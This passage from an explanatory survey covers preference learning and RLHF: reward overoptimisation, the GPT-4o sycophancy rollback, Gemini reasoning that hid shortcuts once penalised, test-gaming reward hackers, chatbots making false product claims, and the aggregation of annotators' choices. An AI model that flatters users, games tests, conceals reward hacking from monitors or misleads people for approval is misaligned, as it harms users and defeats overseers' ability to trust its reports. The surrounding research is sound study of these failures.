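The usual training signals do little to help a developer notice this decline. Among models of the same size, neither DPO's loss nor the accuracy of its implicit reward had a clear relationship with the quality of the summaries. A falling probability for the preferred responses isn't a reliable warning either, because that probability fell while the summaries were improving and kept falling after they began to get worse. This is consistent with the refusal experiment described earlier, where the lost probability went to harmful answers, but a developer can't tell from the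 drop alone whether the model is getting better or worse.

The experiments used modest models, GPT-4 as the judge, and a fixed set of comparisons for training. Still, the main result refutes the claim that removing the reward model removes overoptimisation. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) treats overoptimisation as a well-known weakness of DPO and proposes a new algorithm to reduce it.

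### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

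OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weights on these signals shape how the model behaves. The April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT as a signal and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

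This can happen without anyone reducing the weight of an old signal. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, and the flattering answer scores 2 points higher on thumbs ratings. (OpenAI hasn't published its signal weights, and these numbers are invented.) If the primary signal's weight stays fixed, the honest answer leads by 0.5 when thumbs ratings count a quarter as much, but the flattering one leads by 0.5 when they count three quarters as much.

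The tests before release should have caught the change. The company's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. Those with the new version seemed to like it. But the reactions counted included thumbs ratings, which training had just begun to optimise, as well as side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well.

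Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the model anyway because the user data was favourable, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results are good.

This is the clearest public case of a reward that measured the wrong thing in a product with, by the company's count, 500 million weekly users. How much each change contributed is less clear, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the thumbs signal and kept the other changes. The company notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal can help detect bad answers even though maximising it can be dangerous.

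### How well the remedies work

**KL limits** prevent the worst outcomes but don't seem to improve the reward. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a penalty had the same effect on it as stopping training sooner. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between the two. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

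In practice, it is hard to decide how far to optimise. In the example with invented statistics, β = 2 is a good choice and β = 0.5 is a very bad one, but someone who could see only the proxy score would choose 0.5. As a rough guide, the formula from Aouad and colleagues implies that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. But its constants depend on quantities like *p* that developers don't know, so developers would still need separate judgements of quality to find where quality peaks.

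**Reward ensembles** use several reward models and treat a response's scores as less reliable when they differ. Suppose three models score the invented statistics at 5, 2 and −1 but give the other answers matching scores. If training uses the lowest score, the average true reward at β = 0.5 is 0.65 instead of −2.66. With the single faulty model, the best average at any β is about 0.26. An ensemble can therefore raise the highest achievable average true reward, which a KL limit can't do.

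The benefit depends on the models making different mistakes. If every annotator preferred confident answers, every model trained on their choices would too, and even the lowest score for a confident answer would be too high. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), whom Aouad and colleagues cite, conclude in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Barla and colleagues apply the same idea to DPO. They train several policies on separate portions of the comparisons and combine them so that the result favours responses on which the policies agree. They prove that, in a simplified setting, this works if the data cover one good policy well, whereas the guarantees for ordinary DPO require the data to cover every policy.

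Fresh labels correct the reward where the policy has moved. Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment showed on a small scale what can go wrong without them. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If a developer splits training into *k* equal stages and fits a new reward model before each, the final gold score should rise by b·d·log k. Four stages would add 1.4·b·d, and sixteen would add twice that. This gain was predicted rather than measured, and the prediction assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first. It also leaves *a* unchanged, so new labels wouldn't recover the quality lost to ordinary noise.

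Collecting labels during training also gives the system a chance to influence them. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) showed in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that an agent which learns its reward while pursuing it may steer the learning towards a reward that is easier to earn, or avoid learning at all. They analysed idealised agents, and nothing suggests that GPT-4o planned to steer its training in this way. But its thumbs ratings were fresh labels from real users, and they made its sycophancy worse. New labels help when the old ones didn't cover the policy's current behaviour, but not when people approve of the wrong thing.

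**Penalising a known fault** can hide it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's safety card, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and that in a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalised run was small and not part of any released model.

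**Checkable rewards**, such as whether code passes a set of tests, avoid errors in modelling people's choices. But the tests can be incomplete or wrong, and code can pass them without working as intended. Even when the checks are correct, a model may learn to game tests. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes a model that did so from training examples whose labels were all correct. The warning signs were easy to miss because only half of the reasoning texts in the training data mentioned a test case.

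Checks also don't correct behaviour they don't measure. A program that marks maths answers doesn't penalise flattery, which may be why OLMo 3 was still sycophantic after its final stage of training.

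## Whether people's choices reveal their values

The users who gave GPT-4o's flattering answers a thumbs-up presumably liked them, so predicting their ratings more accurately wouldn't have prevented the flattery. Whether such ratings are good evidence of what people want depends on whether the system should follow a person's words, her habits, her considered wishes or something else.

### Six possible targets

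*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could follow, which often but not always lead to the same action. Suppose one partner in the couple from the earlier example gambles more than she would like. She tells an assistant with access to their joint account, "Make sure he never worries about money."

| Target | What the assistant follows | What it might do |
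|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Her literal words | Hide the balance from her partner |
| Expressed intentions | What she means | Pay the bills on time and keep some money in reserve |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Top up her betting account, as she does most evenings |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Cap her betting at the limit she would choose after seeing a year's losses |
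| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Block all betting and move the joint savings into her name |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | Leave his share alone and urge her to tell him about the losses |

The last two rows differ because, as Gabriel points out, something can be in a person's interest without her being entitled to it. Gabriel uses "values" to mean moral standards, which is narrower than the earlier sense of any standard a person would cite as a reason.

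According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), existing alignment methods rely heavily on preferences, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want. Gabriel has three objections to following revealed preferences. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or impatience. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. Finally, preferences adapt to circumstances, so someone who has had few opportunities may ask for little because she believes she can't hope for more. Behaviour also provides little evidence about rare situations such as emergencies, where a mistake could matter most.

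Informed preferences avoid errors of fact and reasoning, but a person can understand the odds and still want to gamble her rent money. An assistant that followed her interests would stop her, but it would need some way to weigh her interests against her partner's. Gabriel therefore favours moral principles that leave people free to direct the system within limits. One example is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people do as they wish unless they harm someone else.

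### What preferences leave out

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue more broadly against using preferences as the target of alignment. In the single-user case, they reject three common assumptions: that a reward function can represent what a person values, that a rational agent must maximise such a function, and that a system is aligned with someone if it satisfies her preferences.

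One objection to reward functions is that some options may not be comparable. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option, yet not find them equally good. If she did find them equally good, an extra £100 for emigrating would make her prefer to emigrate, and for many people it wouldn't. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a numerical score, and two scores are either equal or one is higher. If an annotator has to choose between such options, her choice looks the same in the data as a real preference.

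Some decision theorists argue that a rational person must be able to rank all her options, or others could exploit her. Suppose she has an offer to emigrate with a £1,000 bonus. Someone offers to swap it for staying at home, and she agrees because she prefers neither. He then offers to swap staying at home for emigrating without the bonus, and she agrees again, which leaves her with her original offer minus £1,000. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on other philosophers' proposal that she can refuse any option worse than one she has already given up. This rule blocks the second swap without requiring her to rank emigrating against staying. So a reward model that ranks the two options adds a judgement she hasn't made, rather than correcting a failure of rationality.

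They think the third assumption fails because preferences change and depend on context. They accept that learned rewards work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality. An assistant that helps someone for years has a harder task because that person may want different things at different times.

They propose that a system should instead meet the standards of its role. A good general-purpose assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. It helps her understand hard choices but leaves the decision to her, and it gives weight to her values as well as her immediate requests. It may also refuse to harm others. In the gambling case, the assistant would probably show her the losses, offer a cap and decline to hide the balance from her partner.

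Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, although developers describe it as learning preferences. An annotator who marks the pooled answer as more helpful may not want to pool her own money. She is judging how well the answer meets a standard, so her choice is evidence of what she thinks helpfulness requires, and only indirectly of what she wants for herself.

### Informed preferences and paternalism

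A defender of preferences can reply that if the user's own wishes don't settle what a good assistant does, a developer or a committee will decide what is good for her. Her informed preferences may be the least paternalistic evidence available, because relying on them corrects her mistakes but leaves her aims alone.

This is a good reply when the decision mainly affects her and her mistake is about facts. If she underestimates her losses, telling her the total respects her aims more than blocking her account does. The reply is also a reason to be cautious about adapted preferences. A developer who discounts someone's contentment because their life has been hard needs good evidence that they would want something else.

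But nobody can observe an informed preference directly. A developer has to predict what a person would want if she knew more, and "you would agree if you understood" is a familiar excuse for overruling people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call informed preferences a partial solution because they help when a person is learning facts or discovering what she enjoys, but not when her aims change. Someone who adopts a religious way of life at forty may reject what she wanted at thirty without having learned any fact that shows which aims were right. A system that serves her current preferences might even steer her towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

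Role-based standards also leave some conflicts unresolved. If the woman who agreed to a betting cap asks the assistant one evening to lift it, respect for her autonomy favours lifting it, while respect for her longer-term values favours waiting. The idea of a good assistant doesn't settle which should take priority, so the developer has to decide. A sensible standard for assistants would defer heavily to a person's informed preferences in most of her own affairs, so the two positions are closer in practice than they sound. They differ more when her wishes would harm someone else or when she has no settled preference. Where possible, the least presumptuous way to learn her informed preference is to give her the information and ask again.

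### Judging after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds a version of this into training. Its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows judges what happened after a conversation before they evaluate it.

The main experiment was a shopping task, with similar tasks for restaurants and online courses. A buyer needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three televisions, but the buyer has to ask about them. In the immediate version, the judge compares two conversations as soon as they end. In the hindsight version, the judge compares them after a simulated buyer has decided and learned whether the purchase meets the requirement. The language model Llama-3.1-70B played both buyer and judge, and produced 10,000 training comparisons for each task. The researchers then trained smaller Llama chatbots, some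 with PPO and some with DPO.

They also measured how well each buyer actually did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that lacked the required feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of a suitable item divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable television cost $400 scored 0.8. When the chatbot was trained on immediate judgements, simulated satisfaction rose but this true score fell below zero. In one conversation, it claimed that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

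The researchers then ran a study with 200 people, half of whom used each kind of chatbot. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 before and after learning how their decision had turned out. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
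| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have judged the chatbots equally good. Immediate approval reflected almost nothing that mattered to the buyers, because they liked false promises as much as true ones until they learned the outcome.

RLHS can help even if its simulated consequences are imperfect. In ordinary feedback, the chatbot's words can change what the judge expects to happen, so training rewards exaggeration. In RLHS, the simulator predicts the outcome without relying on the chatbot's account, so the chatbot can't increase its reward by describing the outcome as better than it is.

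However, the task was well suited to hindsight because the researchers told participants what to want, and an item either had the feature or didn't. For the couple, a simulator would have to predict how pooling their money would affect the relationship over several years, and the partners might disagree about whether the result was good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations. Participants in the human study made no real purchases, and the training judgements didn't come from people. The study is good evidence that immediate approval can differ from informed preference, but it didn't test whether informed preferences match people's values.

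### Scoring answers against written principles

Developers can also write down the standards they want a system to meet. In constitutional AI, a language model uses written principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and the developer trains it on the revisions. The model then compares answers against the principles, and its comparisons supply the reward for reinforcement learning. In one prompt for judging harmlessness, the model had to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person would more likely say".

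This measures how a model interprets a principle, not what users prefer. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the method was competitive with preference models trained on human labels, and a separate estimate that ranking outputs with a language model costs a tenth as much as having people do it. They object that the less harmful of two answers may still be harmful, and that choosing for wisdom, politeness or friendliness can lead to different answers. For example, a polite reply to the woman in the gambling case might avoid mentioning her losses.

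Principles conflict often enough that the method of combining them matters. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they feel tired and can't concentrate. An accurate answer might mention depression, diabetes or even a brain tumour, but a principle of reducing patients' anxiety favours a gentler reply. The paper quotes Anthropic's description of its method, in which the model draws one principle for each judgement rather than considering every principle every time.

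Drawing principles this way gives them weights that perhaps nobody intended. Suppose four principles apply to a pair of answers, three favouring answer A and one favouring answer B. If the model draws each principle equally often and always follows the one it draws, A wins 75% of the judgements, and a Bradley–Terry reward model learns a reward gap of log 3, about 1.10. If the developer then adds a reworded copy of one of the three, the constitution still expresses the same ideas, but A wins 80% of the judgements and the gap grows to log 4, about 1.39.

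*Rubric-based rewards* make the weights explicit. A rubric lists criteria for a prompt and assigns points to each. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the total of their points. For the couple's question, a rubric might award two points for explaining how each option affects the lower earner, award one for suggesting that the partners compare their spending, and subtract two for assuming that one arrangement suits everyone. A developer can see why an answer scored well and change a weight without collecting new comparisons. But the points only measure whether an answer meets the listed criteria, and somebody has to decide that explaining the effect on the lower earner is worth twice as much as suggesting a comparison of spending.

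### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to get more specific standards from people themselves. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and gave them a choice of three difficult questions for a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and another from a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework. The third asked what weapons the January 6 rioters had used.

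In this process, *moral graph elicitation*, GPT-4 first interviews each participant about what the chatbot should consider. If someone answers with a slogan, GPT-4 asks what good thing the slogan protects, or when they have acted on it in their own life. It then writes a *values card*, which lists what a person who holds the value pays attention to. With a card about autonomy, the chatbot might look for ways to help the girl make her own choice without imposing an agenda. Overall, 97% of participants arrived at a card, and even those who began with statements such as "Abortion is murder" usually could.

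Next, participants read short stories in which a person moves from one value to another in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress, and say whether the person became wiser. A value counts as wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with other concerns. When most participants agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the wiser one. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed for web pages, which ranks a value higher if the values pointing to it are highly ranked.

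Among participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. The graph also seemed to give weight to relevant experience. "Informed Autonomy", the value most often expressed by women who had had or considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, though it fell slightly in a simple count of votes. Participants endorsed cards written for another question about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% against 38.2%), which suggests that the values weren't tied to one situation.

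However, GPT-4 wrote the stories and was instructed to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. Researchers could test this by showing other participants equally well-written stories in which the person moves in the opposite direction. If most of them agreed with those too, the arrows would show little about wisdom. The researchers recognise the risk of bias from the model. They didn't report training a chatbot on the graph, so the trial shows that people can produce and accept such a target, but not that training on it leads to better answers.

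### Who decides when principles conflict

Buyl and colleagues measured how much room written principles leave for judgement, which they call *discretion*. They used two datasets of human comparisons, the harmlessness part of HH and a similar safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged which one, if either, each of 21 principles favoured. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In others, at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, which the researchers call consensus. In the remaining pairs, no principle favoured either answer.

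When principles conflicted, people's choices showed which ones they considered more important. HH's annotators most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle took priority every time. They gave low priority to being helpful or obedient and to protecting free speech, as one might expect in data about harmlessness. The training data already contained these priorities, although nobody had written them down.

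Annotators also chose against the consensus in 28.9% of the HH pairs that had one, and in 14.4% of those in the other dataset. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests instead that the annotators misread or ignored the principles. But HH's annotators never received this list, and they may have cared about something missing from it. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what a principle favoured. When it acted as an annotator, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, which is unsurprising because the consensus came from its own judgements.

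Reward models trained on HH learned the annotators' priorities fairly well. The two that Buyl and colleagues trained put 14% and 21% of pairs of principles in the opposite order from the annotators. The language models trained against those reward models did so for 71% and 44% of pairs, about the same as before that training. Buyl and colleagues take this as a sign that RLHF may not pass human priorities on to the final model. The evidence is weak, because they asked the language models to pick the better of two answers, whereas RLHF had trained them to write answers. The model that reversed 71% of pairs also went against the consensus about two thirds of the time, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it handled the question badly.

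More specific principles would conflict less often, but Buyl and colleagues point out that they would also leave more cases uncovered. The moral graph reduces conflict by attaching each value to a context, but someone has to decide which context applies. A parent asking how to discipline a child may also be in distress, and the graph could recommend a different value for each context. The researchers also left about 4% of conflicts between values unresolved, so a model trained on the graph would need another way to settle them.

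*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who have to weigh competing interests when rules and earlier cases support more than one answer. Judges also give reasons for their decisions, and later judges can use those reasons. But the standard losses for reward models and DPO use only an annotator's choice, even when she has explained it.

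## How training on pooled judgements acts as a voting rule

When annotators disagree about which response is better, training has to combine their choices into a single reward function or policy. Developers seldom choose a rule for this, but the standard loss function implies one. Under ideal conditions, training with this loss ranks responses in the same order as a voting method called the Borda count.

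### Disagreement that isn't error

Pooling would be harmless if annotators disagreed only through carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs of responses, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000. Several people judged each pair. Their agreement was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

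The researchers then sorted examples by cause. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. For instance, when someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Unclear prompts accounted for about a fifth of disagreements in each dataset. Mistakes in the responses, which some annotators miss or consider minor, contributed to 14% and 24% respectively. Sorting takes judgement, and three of the researchers agreed only moderately when classifying the same examples. Still, most of the disagreements look like differences of taste or interpretation.

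*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers a much wider group. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, rated language models' answers in 8,011 conversations, many of them about contested values. *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the data to study personalisation, reports that each participant first wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave, so researchers can compare ratings with stated views. Because participants held their own conversations, the dataset doesn't yield a simple agreement rate. All were English-speaking online workers, and only the British and American samples included groups matched to the census.

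People may also find several answers acceptable. Asked when Malaysia became independent, for example, someone could accept both 1957, when Malaya did, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed from Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians accept or reject each of three answers to local questions, with three people per question. At least two answers won majority approval on 85 of 107 questions (79%), but about 80% would have done so if participants had accepted answers at random at their overall rate of 65%. Better evidence is that participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of their judgements. Forcing them to choose one in those cases would have recorded a loss for an answer they found acceptable.

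### Why the fitted rewards follow Borda scores

Jean-Charles de Borda's method gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. The *Borda score* is the same idea expressed as a probability, the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative:

Borda(y) = Σ D(z) · P(y preferred to z)

The sum is over all responses z, and D(z) is the share of z among the responses drawn for comparison. A response compared with itself counts as half a win.

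The earlier example, where annotators split 73 to 27 between opposite rankings, partly shows the result. The best Bradley–Terry fit predicts that the pooled answer beats the mixed one 66% of the time and the separate one 80% of the time. The true figure is 73% for both, which is exactly the average of the two predictions.

This always happens if the developer has unlimited comparisons, draws both responses in each comparison independently from D, and lets every response have its own reward. Suppose the developer raises r(y) slightly. For comparisons between y and z, the logistic loss then changes at a rate equal to the predicted chance that y wins minus the actual chance. At the best fit, no small change can reduce the total loss, so these differences must cancel out across all the responses y might face:

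Σ D(z) · σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = Σ D(z) · P(y preferred to z) = Borda(y)

The left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict for y. Suppose response A has a higher reward than response B. Because the logistic function σ is strictly increasing, A has a higher predicted chance than B of beating each opponent, so its average is also higher. By the equation, A then has the higher Borda score. If the rewards are equal, so are the scores. Ranking responses by reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

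*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this for RLHF, although Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. Developers often add a small penalty on large rewards so that the fit has a finite solution. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) showed that this adds a term λ·r(y) to the left-hand side, where λ is the strength of the penalty. This term also increases with the reward, so the order stays the same.

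DPO minimises the same loss with its implicit reward in place of r, and Shirali and colleagues showed that the same argument applies. Training therefore multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that is larger for responses with higher Borda scores. The proof establishes only this order, although some accounts, including Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation*, describe the factor as proportional to the Borda score. In the 73–27 example at β = 1, DPO doubles the probability of the pooled answer and halves that of the separate one, so the factors have a ratio of four to one, while the Borda scores, 0.65 and 0.35, have a ratio of less than two to one.

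### Strong preferences count for little

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American programme for low-income students. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that mentioning the grant lowers reward by 1 for each of the 80% who don't need it and raises it by 10 for each of the other 20%. Average welfare, the mean reward across users, rises by 1.2. But if people always pick the answer they prefer, an answer that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons with one that doesn't, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often.

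If people choose without error, a response's Borda score is its average percentile across their individual rankings. How strongly someone prefers one response to another affects the score only through the number of other responses ranked between them. If people choose noisily, the strength of a preference has some effect, because people pick the response they prefer more reliably when the gap is larger. This effect fades at large gaps, where the logistic curve flattens.

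In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users (type A) want long summaries, a third (type B) want short ones, and a third (type C) slightly prefer medium-length ones. The last two columns follow from the Bradley–Terry formula.

| User type | Reward for short | Reward for medium | Reward for long | Picks medium over short | Picks medium over long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 73% | 5% |
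| B | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5% | 73% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 | 50.3% | 50.3% |

Short and long summaries tie for the highest average welfare. But if the data contain all three lengths equally often, the medium summary has the highest Borda score, 0.502 to 0.499. Type A users prefer long to medium three times as strongly as type C users prefer medium to long, but they choose the summary they prefer only somewhat more often, 95% of the time against 73%.

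Because the margin is so small, the medium summary's fitted reward is only 0.013 higher than the others'. At β = 1, training on this reward hardly changes a policy that starts out producing each length a third of the time, whereas training it on average welfare would cut medium summaries to 26%. The margin is small because people's choices are noisy. If everyone always picked the summary they valued more, medium would beat each of the others two to one.

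Some people would call the medium summary the right answer. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring responses that many people find acceptable over ones that divide them, and note the old complaint that this rewards blandness. Whether that is a fault depends on whether type A really gains four times as much from a long summary as type C does from a medium one, and we can't compare gains between people from their choices alone.

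Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, except for some unusual distributions, the Borda order and the average-welfare order match if individual departures from the average reward are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The summaries don't meet this condition because everyone gives the medium one a 1, while the long one gets a 4 from some people and a 0 from the rest.

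### The mix of responses can decide the winner

The formula for the Borda score contains D, the mix of responses that annotators see. People's preferences don't depend on that mix, but the ranking does. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half the users are type A and half are type B:

| User type | Response X | Response Y | Response Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
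| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Y has the highest average welfare. Users choose Y over X 50.2% of the time, but they choose X over Z 57% of the time and Y over Z only 52%, so comparisons with Z help X more. Y ranks above X when Z makes up 2% of the responses in the data and the other two share the rest equally, but X ranks above Y when Z makes up 4%. This happens even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's preferences. The ranking also depends on choice sharpness, which is how reliably annotators pick the response they value more. When all three responses are equally common, X ranks above Y, but halving everyone's choice sharpness puts Y back above X.

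The Borda scores of X and Y differ by about a thousandth or less in both the 2% and 4% cases, so the example proves that a reversal can happen but doesn't show that it matters much. Shirali and colleagues also looked for the effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people who named neither party. When the four answers were sampled equally, the Borda winner was the third answer, next to "not at all likely", although no group ranked it first. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Moderately changing how often each answer was sampled changed the Borda winner. The rewards depend on an assumed model of choice, and people reporting their own plans aren't judging a chatbot, but the disagreement among respondents is real.

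Near-duplicate answers can unintentionally change the mix being compared, and this can change which answer wins. Suppose 70% of annotators rank the couple's options pooled, mixed, separate, and 30% rank them mixed, separate, pooled. With one answer of each kind, the pooled answer has a Borda score of 0.63 and the mixed answer 0.60. If we then add a paraphrase of the separate answer, which nobody ranks first, and everyone likes both versions equally, the pooled answer rises to 0.65 and the mixed answer to 0.70. The mixed answer now wins, even though 70% of annotators rank the pooled answer first, because everyone prefers the mixed answer to both copies of the separate one.

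Language models routinely produce such paraphrases, since their samples cluster around a few typical answers. Procaccia and colleagues proved that adding a near-duplicate can substantially change the standard fit. Their remedy weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. In the example, the two separate answers would split one weight between them, and the pooled answer would win again.

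The weighted fit is provably stable as long as people's preferences change smoothly from one response to a nearby one. In a test on a single prompt, with language models acting as annotators, adding near-duplicates disturbed the standard reward model significantly more than the weighted one. But the developer has to decide when two answers are close. A measure based on wording might treat "open a joint account" and "don't open a joint account" as near-duplicates, and the weighting would then discount a difference that people care about.

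### Overruling a unanimous preference

A rule that combines preferences should at least rank A above B when everyone prefers A to B. Borda scores do this because anyone who prefers B to some other response also prefers A to it, so A does at least as well as B against every other response and also beats B. But this guarantee covers only fits that give each response its own reward, and a real reward model computes rewards from features that many responses share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fit can rank B above A even though every annotator prefers A.

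Their construction works for the couple's question with the 73–27 split. Each answer gets one score for how much sharing it recommends (2 for pooled, 1 for mixed, 0 for separate) and another for how much it encourages the partners to talk about money (1 for pooled and mixed, 0 for separate). The construction then adds a near copy of each answer that recommends very slightly less sharing. The copy of the separate answer also encourages slightly more talking. The 73% like sharing, but they like talking so much that they prefer this copy to the original. The 27% want less sharing and don't care about talking, so they prefer the copy too.

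The reward model has to fit all the comparisons with one weight per feature. Most of the loss comes from comparisons between the three kinds of answer, and a reward gap of 0.68 between neighbours fits those best. A weight of 0.68 on sharing and almost zero on talking produces these gaps. The copy of the separate answer recommends less sharing than the original, so it gets a lower reward even though everyone prefers it. The unanimous comparison can't correct this, because the two answers are so alike that it has little effect on the weights.

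The two rewards in this example are very close by design, so the error would do little damage. The theorem covers most convex losses, not just the logistic loss used in the example. It assumes fixed features, whereas large reward models learn theirs, but Halpern and colleagues cite later work that extends the theorem to some richer reward functions. Ge and colleagues designed another rule for weighted-sum rewards that respects both unanimous preferences and consistent majorities, so the failure comes from minimising a loss, not from the features alone.

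### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Sometimes no ranking matches what majorities want. Suppose a third of people rank three options one way (pooled, mixed, separate), another third rank them differently (mixed, separate, pooled), and the rest choose a third order (separate, pooled, mixed). Then two thirds prefer pooled to mixed, two thirds prefer mixed to separate, and two thirds prefer separate to pooled. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop called a *Condorcet cycle*.

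No reward function can reproduce these figures. Under Bradley–Terry, a win rate of two thirds implies a reward gap of log 2, or 0.69. The three gaps around the cycle would then sum to 2.08, but reward gaps around any cycle must sum to zero because it ends at the answer where it began. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair. Training then leaves the policy at the reference policy, as if people were indifferent. Cycles like this are the contradictions that a more detailed reward model can expose, as Dong and colleagues found.

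*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that, with as few as three annotators, a cycle somewhere among the responses becomes almost certain as their number grows. The result doesn't show how often cycles affect the top answers. If everyone has a favourite amount of sharing and likes an answer less the further it is from that amount, majorities can't form a cycle. The cycle above depends on the people who rank the mixed answer last, behind both extremes. Cycles are probably more common when answers differ in several ways at once, such as length, tone and advice.

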